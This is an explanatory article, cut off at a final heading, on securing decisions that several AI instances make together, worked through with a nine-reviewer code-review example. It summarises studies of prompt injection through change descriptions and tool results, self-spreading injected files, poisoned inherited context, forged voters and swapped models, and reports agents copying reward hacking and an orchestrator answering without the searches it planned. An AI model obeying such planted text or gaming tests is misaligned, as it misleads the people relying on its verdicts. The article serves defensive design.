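# Securing decisions that many AI instances make together

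## How many instances produce one output

Many AI products now answer one request by running several copies of a language model, or several different models, and combining their outputs. A language model is a program that reads and writes text, including code and commands for other programs. The user usually sees only the combined result, such as a research summary, a finished program, or a yes or no. If some of the copies made mistakes, or an attacker gained control of one, that result may be wrong without looking any different.

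An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own input and context. The context is the text available to that copy while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the steps it has already taken. Instances of the same model start out identical and differ only in what they read and in the randomness of how models write. A *worker* is an instance that does part of the task or casts one vote. The *orchestrator* is the instance or program that hands out the work and reads the results. The *aggregator* is whatever turns the workers' answers into one output. It may be simple code that counts votes or another model that reads the answers and writes a synthesis. This choice affects security because a model may follow an instruction hidden in an answer, while vote-counting code ignores the answer's wording.

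Coding agents, which let a model read and change a software project, are a clear example of this arrangement. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main session can start subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated Claude instance that takes a task, does the work and returns only the result. The main session is the orchestrator, and usually the aggregator too. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, a subagent can run on a cheaper model than the main session and can start further subagents, so more instances may contribute to an answer than the user expects. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents now widely support this pattern. It has also spread beyond programming. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT has been able to run multiple agents on different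 parts of a task in parallel since October 16, 2026.

Besides speed, one reason to build systems this way is that a model's context fills up. OpenAI's *Subagents* concept guide, written for its coding agent Codex, warns that a main conversation filled with exploration notes, test logs and command output can become less reliable over time. A worker can keep that material in its own context and return only a summary. But if a worker reads forty files and reports "no problems found", the orchestrator can't tell from that summary alone whether it is sound, careless or manipulated.

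One example runs throughout. A programmer at a company that maintains payment software proposes a change to nine files. Nine instances review the change, and the system returns one verdict, merge or reject. Each instance is wrong 10% of the time. The company and the 10% are invented, but similar systems are on sale. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents read a proposed change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A verification step checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour. The service then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

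Code Review always reports a neutral result to GitHub, so it never blocks a merge on its own. It also publishes a machine-readable count of findings by severity, and a customer can use ordinary code as the aggregator by writing a script that blocks the merge if any finding is rated important. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs the service on nearly every change its own engineers propose, and that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That increase doesn't show whether the comments were correct.

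### Four layouts

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent (a model that uses tools and reads the results in a loop) with four ways of connecting several agents.

In the simplest layout, independent workers send their answers to an aggregator and exchange nothing with each other. OpenAI's *Subagents* setup guide describes a version for large batches, in which Codex reads a spreadsheet, starts one worker per row (for example, one per file to review), and exports the combined results as another spreadsheet. The aggregator's role varies widely. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it only joined the answers together, without comparing them or taking a vote, so their results for independent workers don't show how well voting works.

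Subagents are usually arranged as workers under an orchestrator. Google's research assistant Co-Scientist also uses this layout. Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* describes a supervisor agent that breaks a research goal into tasks, allocates resources and coordinates specialized agents. The orchestrator and workers can pass work back and forth for several rounds. According to Kim and colleagues, the orchestrator's policy determines how to combine the answers, whether to override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when to stop. Anyone who controls the orchestrator therefore controls the output, no matter how many of the workers are sound.

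Instances can also exchange messages directly as peers, with no single component deciding the output. In the study, they debated over several rounds and then reached a consensus. After the first round, every answer depends partly on what the other instances wrote, so one instance's mistake can spread directly to all the others.

The fourth layout is a mixture, in which an orchestrator directs the other instances and some messages pass directly between them. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of this kind, off by default, in which a lead session assigns work while its teammates message each other and claim tasks from a shared list. Once a user turns the feature on, any subagent that Claude names normally starts as a teammate, so a system that its builder thinks of as orchestrated can become a mixture without anyone asking for it. An auditor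 should therefore examine the layout that actually ran.

The table applies the four layouts to the nine reviewers. Its last column gives the coordination overhead relative to a single agent, as measured in the study's own experiments.

| Layout | Channels among nine workers | What produces the output | Overhead in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | 9, each from a worker to the aggregator | Aggregator | 58% |
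| Workers under an orchestrator | 9, each running both ways | Orchestrator | 285% |
| Peers | 36 pairs | Consensus after debate | 263% |
| Mixture | 9, plus some of the 36 pairs | Orchestrator, after exchanges among workers | 515% |

The layouts also differ in how far they pass on one worker's error, and those without a central check tended to do worse.

### Splitting and replication

A layout determines which instances send text to which others, but not what each worker works on. *Splitting* gives each instance a different part of the task. *Replication* gives several instances the same task and compares their answers.

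Suppose the payment company splits the review, one file to each instance. The verdict now rests on nine judgments, and all nine must be right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself nine times, or 39%, so the verdict fails

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% of the time.

Suppose nine instances review a change, each is right 90% of the time, and the change merges only if all nine approve. If the change is sound, at least one instance will wrongly object 61% of the time, so the panel is wrong more often than right. The rule does much better when one file contains a real defect. The defective change merges only if the instance reading that file misses the defect (10%) and the other eight raise no false alarm (43%), which happens about 4% of the time. But finding the defect still depends on a single instance, because no other instance opens that file.

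Now suppose all nine review the whole change and the majority decides. The verdict is wrong only if at least five instances are wrong about the same change. There are 126 ways to pick five instances out of nine, and each has a probability of 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, which gives 0.083%. The cases with six or more wrong instances add another 0.006%:

P(wrong verdict) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.09%.

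That is about one verdict in 1,100, compared with one in ten for a single reviewer. The failure rate is nearly 700 times lower than when the nine instances divided the change among themselves, although each instance errs as often as before. The company now needs nine readings of the whole change instead of one.

Both figures depend on assumptions. An instance that has to read nine files may well err more often than one that reads a single file. More seriously, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. The 0.09% figure holds only if their mistakes are independent, so it is best treated as a lower bound.

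When a task is split among workers, one bad worker can spoil the output, but a misleading passage in one file reaches only the worker that reads that file. When nine workers each do the same task, the other eight can outvote a bad one, but a misleading passage, a flawed instruction or a gap in the model's knowledge affects all nine. In Anthropic's Code Review, for example, a customer can keep a file named REVIEW.md in the project. The service adds its text to every reviewing agent's instructions at the highest priority, so a badly worded rule in that file misleads every reviewer.

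Splitting a review by file can also miss errors that a reviewer could notice only by seeing several files together, and the 61% does not account for these. For example, one file may compute an amount in cents while another expects dollars. Each file is fine by itself, so nine honest and accurate reviewers, one per file, could all approve a change that charges customers a hundred times too much.

Real products often combine the two. Code Review splits the work by type of defect, but all its agents look at the same change, and the verification step checks each finding again. A sample request in OpenAI's setup guide starts six agents on one change, one each for security, code quality, bugs, race conditions (timing errors), unreliable tests and maintainability. If the security agent misses a flaw, the other five may notice it, but nobody asked them to look for it.

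When answers are too varied to put to a vote, some systems run several attempts at the task and select among them. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes Google's Hypothesis Generation tool, which runs an "idea tournament" where agents generate, debate and evaluate competing scientific hypotheses. If nine independent attempts are each wrong 10% of the time, all nine will be wrong in only one case in a billion. The system's reliability then depends almost entirely on whether the selector can recognize a right answer, and one persuasive wrong attempt may be enough to make it choose badly.

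### Errors, crashes, compromise and Byzantine faults

The nine reviewers' mistakes so far have all been honest. An *honest instance* follows its instructions, though it may still be wrong, and an *honest error* is a mistake it makes. For example, it might misread the rounding code and approve it. Nothing steers an honest error toward the cases where it would do most harm, but it can still spread. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems with many agents, describes how an invented fact, a misrouted message or a wrong command can spread through later rounds of work until the original cause is hard to find.

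An instance *crashes* when it stops without answering or doesn't answer in time. Crashes are easy to detect if the system checks for them. In its spreadsheet batches, Codex requires every worker to report exactly once and marks the row with an error when a worker exits without reporting. Designers must also decide what happens after a crash. When a Code Review run fails or times out, its result is still neutral, so the merge can go ahead unreviewed. If three of the nine payment reviewers never answer, the designers must have decided beforehand whether a merge needs five votes (a majority of the nine) or four (a majority of the six that answered).

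An instance is *compromised* when an attacker, or an aim of its own, controls its output. One common route is *prompt injection*, which is text in the material a model reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the proposed code could contain a comment addressed to the reviewers rather than to programmers. An attacker might also replace the model with another, or training might have left the model with an aim that its developers did not intend. The 10% error rate is a poor guide to how such an instance will behave. An attacker who wants to get one theft past the reviewers needs a wrong answer on only one change, so the compromised instance can be right about every other change and have an excellent record.

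A *Byzantine fault* is a fault with no limit on behaviour. The faulty party may stay silent, lie, or tell different parties different things, so the term covers both crashes and compromise. The name comes from a thought experiment in distributed computing about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. How far a faulty instance can mislead others depends on the layout. An independent worker sends one answer to one aggregator and has nobody else to mislead. A peer can tell four other peers that it found a flaw and the remaining four that it approves, leaving the honest instances to argue from different facts. Checking the format of messages offers little protection. Claude Code removes malformed entries from a teammate's mailbox, but a false statement in the correct format passes.

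### Three questions about any combined output

A builder or auditor can ask three questions about an output that many instances produced. The first is whether enough instances answered correctly. For the payment change, all nine must be correct if the company splits the work among them, and at least five if it gives each of them the same work. The second is whether the system combined the answers safely. Nine correct reviews can still lead to a wrong verdict if the aggregator drops some of them, or if the aggregator is a model that follows an instruction planted in one. The third is whether anyone can check either of these things, by confirming that the stated model ran on the stated files or by testing the verdict itself.

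Sometimes an output can be checked so well that it hardly matters how the instances produced it. Google (2026) reported in August that Antigravity Teamwork, its framework for teams of agents that work for hours or days, had solved seven open problems, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, with proofs verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. A reader of such a proof need not know how many agents made mistakes while producing it. No program can check an answer of "merge" in the same way. The company can run its tests, but these cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. For everything else, it has to rely on the nine instances and the rule that combines their answers.

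## Stating which failures the system must survive

A *threat model* is a written statement of what an attacker wants, what the attacker can reach, and what the system must still get right. For a decision that many instances make together, it must also state *f*, the largest number of compromised instances that the system must survive. A tester can check the requirement "The verdict stays right when any two of the nine reviewers are compromised", but "The review should cope with a few bad reviewers" is too vague to test.

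Attacks are usually listed by name, such as prompt injection or data poisoning, but one name can cover attacks on different components, which need different defences. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and sorted the threats by the component they attack. Chu also argues that a control at one layer of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. Designers of a combined decision should ask, for each component, how many instances go wrong together when it fails. For example, having nine reviewers protects a decision well against a fault that reaches one of them, but gives no protection if the fault reaches six.

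| Where corruption enters | How it works | Instances corrupted at once | Do more instances help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An instance misreads the task or the material | One, plus any that build on its answer | Yes, if errors are independent |
| Poisoned material read by one worker | The worker takes text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction | One | Only if others judge the same question from other material |
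| Poisoned material read by all | The text sits in an input that every worker reads, or in a context that they inherit | Up to all | Not if they are copies of one model; a mix of models sometimes helps |
| A compromised worker's message to its peers | Its answer, or a file it leaves behind, misleads whoever reads it | One, then its readers | No, each new reader is a new target |
| Forged or duplicated identities | An attacker adds voters or answers in a worker's place | No honest instance, but the attacker gains votes | Only if the attacker cannot add votes as cheaply |
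| Swapped model | Another model runs under the expected name | Every instance that the same provider serves | Only if other providers serve them |
| Compromised orchestrator or aggregator | It misroutes the work, or drops or overrides answers | Possibly none, yet the output is wrong | No |

### Errors and poisoned inputs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes how an honest error spread in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans told them it wasn't real. The error spread without any attack and despite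 the mix of vendors.

An attacker without access to the system can still poison something that the system reads. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 attack methods, with 50 payloads each, on a pipeline of six agents that analyses financial documents: an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. An attack counted as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Attacks through documents and tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 19% for attacks typed in by a user.

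These rates don't carry over to a system built today, though the list of methods is less dated. Paul and Nandy tested three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and report the highest rate among the three for each method. They also used a fixed set of payloads, and an attacker who adapts to the target may do better.

An attacker who wants one passage to reach all nine reviewers would most obviously put it in the description that accompanies a proposed change. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) undid the fixes for 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 real projects and described each change as harmless or as an improvement. Stock phrases failed and sometimes raised suspicion. When another model rewrote the description after each rejection, 32 of the 33 changes got past the automated reviewers, Claude Code and a commercial service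 called CodeRabbit. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the reviewer as often as needed before submitting the change to the real one, which has one chance to notice. Removing the descriptions restored detection in every affected case.

That remedy doesn't help if the deception is in the code. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an attacker read the reviewer's objections and revise the program over up to five rounds. In one case, the reviewer objected to a faulty check on file paths. The attacker fixed the check and won approval, but the program still followed symbolic links (files that point to other files) out of the permitted folder. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit worked on it. Against reviewers running Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, this attack succeeded 2.5 and 12.5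 times as often, respectively, as the best attack that changed only descriptions or comments. A threat model for code review should therefore state whether the attacker sees the reviewers' objections and how many times the attacker may resubmit.

Using reviewers from different vendors can stop some attacks but not others. In *GitInject* (2026), a forged audit notice in the description of a change led review workflows built on OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to approve it, but not the one built on Claude. If the payment company had run three reviewers on each vendor's system, six of its nine votes would have been wrong. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that worked on all three vendors' coding agents. The change's description contains a fake record of the agent having already opened the code and found it harmless, so the agent merges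 the change without reading it.

Filtering out every hidden instruction would also remove the many that projects write for their own agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) counted 1,519 pieces of hidden text on GitHub in which a project's own agents, maintainers or workflows addressed an AI agent. In 71% of these, agents were coordinating with other agents.

### Spread from instance to instance

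A worker that an attacker controls can corrupt other agents through its answers. In Paul and Nandy's pipeline, injection between agents succeeded in an average of 31% of attempts across four methods. The most effective method, putting instructions into an answer that another agent would read, worked in 36% of attempts. Imitating the format of system messages worked in 34%, and flooding the receiving agent's context until its own instructions lost their effect worked in 28%.

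Most of these methods assume that one agent is already compromised, so the 31% is best read as the chance that its message then compromises another. If a poisoned document compromises the first agent 43% of the time, and the two steps are independent, both succeed about 13% of the time. Paul and Nandy cut the 31% to 2.8% by having agents sign their messages cryptographically and record where each message came from. Signatures stop an outsider from posing as a worker, but a compromised worker can still sign its own false report.

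More recent models differ widely in how easily a peer can sway them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the mission of spreading an ideology among five ordinary coding agents and allowed it only to send messages. One harmful ideology, AI supremacy over humans, took hold in teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but never in teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread more easily, including among the Haiku agents. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread. When the first agent could message only one other agent, its ideas seldom spread any further.

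Instances that share files can spread an injected instruction even if they can't message each other. In *CARI* (2026), an injected instruction told a coding agent to collect the machine's network address and write a new test file containing the same instruction. A fresh agent ran that file and did the same. The chain lasted for all five steps tested with GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codestral-2508, although the agents shared no conversation history.

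Bad behavior can spread between agents without any instruction. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gave clean coding agents examples written by an agent that cheats by writing code that passes the tests without doing the work. Several frontier models copied the cheating from much smaller ones. GPT-5.5 almost never did, although it was easily capable of it.

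An instance can also be compromised from the moment it starts. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined what a sub-agent receives from its parent agent. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, it can receive a copy of the parent's whole context. They gave a main agent a rule to read out a certain file whenever a message contained a certain keyword, then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. The sub-agent read out the file when it received the keyword. Deleting a poisoned instruction from the parent does not remove it from children that already exist. In another demonstration, one sub-agent shut down a sibling when told to, which would remove a vote in a voting system.

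Cai and colleagues reproduced these results with models from five vendors. They report no success rates, so they show that the framework allows such results but not how often they would happen. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so less carries over. But if the payment company's orchestrator reads a poisoned description and then creates nine reviewers with copies of its context, all nine start out compromised.

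Cai and colleagues conclude that changing the model doesn't meaningfully improve security, because the weakness is in the framework. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, reach a similar conclusion from a test with ten agents. Four types of attack each succeeded in more than 60% of runs with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the pipeline recovered in at most 22% of cases. Their formula for attack success doesn't include the model, but it depends on which messages pass between the agents, and the models write those messages. The results of Papadopoulos and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the model hardly matters. A more cautious reading is that the model affects whether a given text influences the agent that reads it, while the layout determines which agents read it and whether anything checks the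 result. A threat model should specify both and be revised when either changes.

### Forged identities and swapped models

When each instance gets a vote, an attacker can control the outcome by adding enough instances, without corrupting any existing ones. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the resulting failure as capture of the quorum, the set of voters whose approval is enough to pass a decision. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain, notes that a new agent identity costs almost nothing. The design gives newcomers the smallest voting weight until honest reviewers have accepted their work, but the paper still calls for further limits. The general remedy is to tie votes to something scarce, such as a deposit, a record of good work, or a place on a fixed list.

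How an outsider gets a vote depends on how the system recognizes its workers. In some of the GitHub projects in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, workers post a hidden claim to a task in a discussion thread, wait, and then reread the thread to see who claimed it first. Anyone who can post in the thread could presumably claim the task too. Bappy and colleagues looked for similar openings in 147 logs of ordinary runs with no attacker. In 77 of them (52.4%), they found the conditions for an unnoticed substitution, typically an agent that repeated a failed call without checking that the same party answered. This figure measures how often a check was missing, not how often an attack would succeed.

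Duplicated votes can also arise by accident. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model write many reports on a single source and then combined them as if each were fresh evidence. The combined estimate's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the extra reports narrowed the range without adding evidence. Bara also proves that it is not possible in general to tell from the reports' text whether they share a source, so the system has to record their provenance.

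A provider might replace the model that the builder chose with a cheaper one, or an intruder might replace it with a tampered one, while keeping its name and its place in the system. The swap affects every instance that the provider serves. Only proof that the stated model ran can rule out a swap. The false name does further damage when the orchestrator is a model, because names influence which models it relies on.

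*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator could consult four sub-agents, one of them with a harmful goal. It tested eight orchestrator models from OpenAI, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax in three *harnesses*, the software that runs a model, gives it tools and passes on results. The orchestrator obtained the harmful answer in 25.9% of tasks when the sub-agents' labels correctly stated which of them belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The examples in the paper change the underlying models along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole rise.

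In a trial with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, proof that the labels were genuine increased the final harm in all three harnesses. Hiding the labels improved most measures, although final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. The study includes no Claude or Gemini orchestrator, and its scores come from a language model that agreed fairly well with human experts, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, a builder can easily hide the labels from the orchestrator and keep the true identities for the auditor.

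### Control of the orchestrator or aggregator

Attacks through the orchestrator succeeded in 28% of 150 attempts in Paul and Nandy's pipeline. They made it send work to the wrong agent (32%), corrupted how it combined results (28%), or kept it from ending a compromised run (24%). Injection between agents succeeded in 31% of 200 attempts, which is too close to 28% to rank the two kinds of attack by success rate. Their consequences differ more, because capturing the orchestrator can give an attacker the verdict, while capturing one reviewer gives only a single vote.

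An orchestrator may also ignore its workers when nobody is attacking the system. Bappy and colleagues report that in 78 of the 147 logs (53.1%) the orchestrator accepted a single result that nothing had cross-checked. The logs come from two benchmarks, and in the one on software repairs a single agent does all the work, so it had no second agent to consult. The paper's percentages imply that 31 of the 147 logs are of this kind. In the example that the paper quotes, the orchestrator planned four searches, carried out none, and answered from what it said it knew from the literature. The 53.1% therefore measures how often a conclusion went unchecked, not how often one malicious worker would get its way.

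Mao and colleagues come closer to measuring that rate. When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the harmful answer, the orchestrator still acted on that answer in 72.0% of cases on average (48% to 100%, depending on the system). Making it consult all four sub-agents cut its acceptance of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks with spreading risk fell by only five percentage points. In tasks with a dangerous recommendation, a safer answer was available 84% of the time but decided the outcome only 25% of the time. Having three honest sub-agents out of four therefore offers little protection if the orchestrator isn't required to follow them.

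### A threat model for the payment review

The payment company has nine reviewers, each wrong 10% of the time, and merges a change if at least five approve. Suppose an attacker submits a flawed change and controls *f* of the reviewers. Those *f* approve, so the change merges if at least 5 − *f* of the 9 − *f* honest reviewers miss the flaw:

P(merge) = Σ C(9 − f, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᶠ⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 − f to 9 − f.

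| Compromised reviewers | Honest reviewers who must miss the flaw | Chance that the flawed change merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 11.4% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 41% |
| 5 | None | 100% |

The company sets *f* = 2 because two is the most compromised reviewers a panel of nine can have and still do better than one honest reviewer working alone, who misses the flaw 10% of the time. With three compromised, the panel does worse than that reviewer. Setting *f* at 4 would work only if the five honest reviewers never erred. If the honest reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, even two compromised reviewers may be too many.

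The number of attempts also matters. If each revised version gives the honest reviewers a fresh chance to err, an attacker with two compromised reviewers has a 7.5% chance of succeeding within three submissions and a 73% chance within fifty. The company therefore sends a change to a human once the panel has rejected it three times.

The other difficulty is that *f* counts instances, while one cause can corrupt several. If three providers each serve three reviewers, one dishonest provider already exceeds the limit. Keeping every provider to two reviewers would take five providers, which the company considers impractical. It reserves *f* for causes that strike reviewers one at a time, such as a poisoned web page that a single reviewer looks up, and deals with the rest separately. Its threat model reads as follows:

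- The outcome to prevent is the merge of a change that lets someone steal or divert payments. A wrong rejection costs time, and the company accepts some of those.
- The attacker has a programmer's stolen account, writes the code and its description, reads the review comments, and can practise on a copy of the system. The attacker cannot alter the orchestrator, the vote counter or code that has already been merged.
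- Any two of the nine reviewers may have Byzantine faults.
- Reviewers don't see the description of the change. They take their instructions from files already merged, because an attacker could otherwise rewrite those instructions in the change under review.
- Each reviewer starts with a fresh context and its own copy of the files, and cannot message or stop the others.
- The company lists the nine reviewers before a change arrives, and each has one vote. Ordinary code counts the votes.
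- A swapped model could affect all nine, so the company requires separate evidence of which model ran.
- The vote does not protect against code that misleads every honest reviewer in the same way, as in the attack by Gong and colleagues. No choice of *f* covers that case, and the company needs a check on the code that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinion.

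## Splitting a task so that one weak instance cannot decide it

Under the payment company's threat model, each of the nine reviewers gets its own copy of the files, but nothing ensures that it reads them. A reviewer that delegates the search to a subagent on a cheaper model votes on another instance's summary. Suppose this raises each reviewer's error rate from 10% to 25%. Even if the errors stay independent, the majority is then wrong in 4.9% of verdicts instead of 0.09%, about 55 times as often. The vote count does not show this increase.

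A review that assigns each file to a single instance is more vulnerable. Suppose eight readers each miss 2% of flaws and a ninth, weaker reader misses 30%. The average miss rate is 5.1%, but an attacker who knows which file the weak reader will get can put a flaw there and have a 30% chance of it being missed. If the company assigns files at random after the programmer submits the change, the attacker's chance falls to 5.1%, but the company can no longer reserve difficult files for specialist readers.

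### A strong orchestrator with a cheaper reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured how a cheaper reader affects a system with a strong orchestrator. They wrote 180 facts, all fictional so that no model could answer from memory, and a question with two possible answers for each. The evidence was in files on disk, where the researchers left the genuine record for each fact and added forged ones that supported the wrong answer. Most of the forgeries could be recognized because they were dated earlier than the record they were meant to correct and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had.

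One type of forgery was a note in which a senior archivist says that people have misread the genuine record. Another, the "stacked" forgery, consisted of five documents in a store of 35 files: such a note, a correction notice, and several later sources repeating the false reading. A run counted as a failure if the system answered correctly from a clean store but gave the attacker's answer once the forgery was added.

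Wang and Mannby ran Claude Code and Codex without changing either tool's code or prompts. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the cheaper worker, and Codex used GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra in the same roles. The table gives the number of failures in 180 runs.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads the store | Cheaper model works alone | Orchestrator delegates to the cheaper model | Orchestrator delegates to its own model |
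|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating did no harm when the worker was as strong as the orchestrator, or when the store contained no forgery (0 failures in 180 in each product). The researchers found the same pattern in a simple agent program they wrote. There, several files repeating the false claim never fooled orchestrators that read the store (0 of 540), but systems with cheaper workers failed in 553 of 900 runs.

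The paper concludes that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, which is a little stronger than its figures support. Against the stacked forgery, the Claude Code system failed on 42% of the facts, while Haiku alone failed on 76%, so a strong orchestrator still helped. The system and Haiku also failed on mostly different facts. With the archivist's note, Claude Code failed on only 5 of the 22 facts that Haiku alone had got wrong, and on 15 that Haiku had got right. Repeated runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time. So a builder can't make the system safe by testing Haiku alone on a list of cases and keeping the ones it passes.

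The table also leaves out forgeries that fooled the orchestrator directly. A plain correction notice misled Codex in 172 of 180 runs when the orchestrator read it, and in all 180 when a cheaper worker did. In Claude Code, the same notice caused 31 failures without delegation and 128 with it. Without its two giveaways, the notice misled both products almost every time, whichever model read it, so a careful reader helps only when a forgery contains signs it can detect.

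Repetition alone never fooled Codex, with or without delegation, and an explicit instruction addressed to automated readers failed wherever the researchers tried it. The attack also failed in a code repository, where a single text search could check the claim. It did work in small trials with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, where systems with cheaper workers failed in 32 of 60 runs and orchestrators that read these stores failed in none of 59. For the payment review, this suggests that claims about what the code does are less vulnerable than claims about matters outside it, such as the company's rounding policy or why an engineer once disabled a check.

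### What gets lost in the handoff

Claude Code let Wang and Mannby see the reports that the orchestrator received. When the orchestrator opened the stacked forgery itself, it noted every time that the provenance (the record of where information came from and who has handled it) was missing. The cheaper worker mentioned this in its report in only 96 of 180 runs. The system failed in 54 of the 84 runs without the warning (64%) and in 21 of the 96 with it (22%). This comparison doesn't prove that the missing warning caused the failures, and the researchers found no such link with the archivist's note.

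The researchers suspect that delegating removes the orchestrator's chance to check the original record. Against the stacked forgery, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns of tool use when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. A direct test, which they haven't run, would keep delegation in place and either require or forbid a look at the original record.

Whether an orchestrator accepts a false report also seems to depend on how the report arrives. Orchestrators accepted the same false report in 85% of cases when a worker returned it as a result, and in 46% when a peer sent it as a message.

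Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain in which an attacker misled a worker, and the worker reported to an aggregator that saw neither the attacker nor the source. Five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. With only one report and no source, they had nothing to compare the report with. When given the source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 cases.

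Despite the results with equal workers, *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that using a strong model everywhere does not prevent honest errors. It tested four models from 2025, each as both orchestrator and worker, on questions that required a web search. For facts older than the models' training data, a single agent and an orchestrator that had to delegate both scored 77%. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%. In the worst case, GPT-5's score on recent economic growth figures fell from 89% to 35%.

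One cause was that orchestrators rewrote the question. Asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of the song with that title. The worker correctly answered 2015. Orchestrators also lost track of failed searches. When a website refused access, a single agent saw the refusal, often found another route, and answered 73% of the affected questions correctly. With forced delegation, only 54% were answered correctly, because the orchestrator saw only the worker's final answer. Telling workers to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's score on the growth figures from 35% to 44% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. A strong reader protects against misread evidence, but it can't correct an orchestrator's change to the question.

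### Two ways of counting amplified errors

Kim and colleagues compared layouts for splitting tasks in a study that has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They ran 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, and report that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for workers under an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure does not mean that independent workers gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

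It is a *trace-level* measure. A trace is the log of everything the agents wrote and did, and the researchers used it to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Their *task-level* measure compares final failures:

task-level amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) ÷ (share of tasks a single agent fails).

They put this ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates are 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent workers and 46.3% for workers under an orchestrator, which gives

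0.630 ÷ 0.534 = 1.18 for independent workers, and
0.537 ÷ 0.534 = 1.01 under an orchestrator.

The two measures differ partly because a team can waste a lot of work and still finish correctly, and because a task with twenty errors in its trace counts as only one failure. The task-level ratio also could not exceed 1.87, even if a team failed every task, because a single agent already failed 53.4% of them. Splitting can do much more damage where a single agent is more reliable. A single payment reviewer errs 10% of the time, but the file-by-file review of a sound change goes wrong 61% of the time, or 6.1 times as often.

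A builder deciding whether to split a task should use the task-level ratio, measured on their own tasks. The trace-level figure is more useful for finding wasted work. It didn't predict success in Kim and colleagues' statistical model once they had accounted for the system's other properties (p = 0.66), and they used a single value of it per layout for all six benchmarks.

The results on individual benchmarks help show when to split a task. With an orchestrator, success was 81% higher than for a single agent on financial analysis, where workers can study revenue and costs separately, but 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before.

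### Where a faulty instance does the most harm

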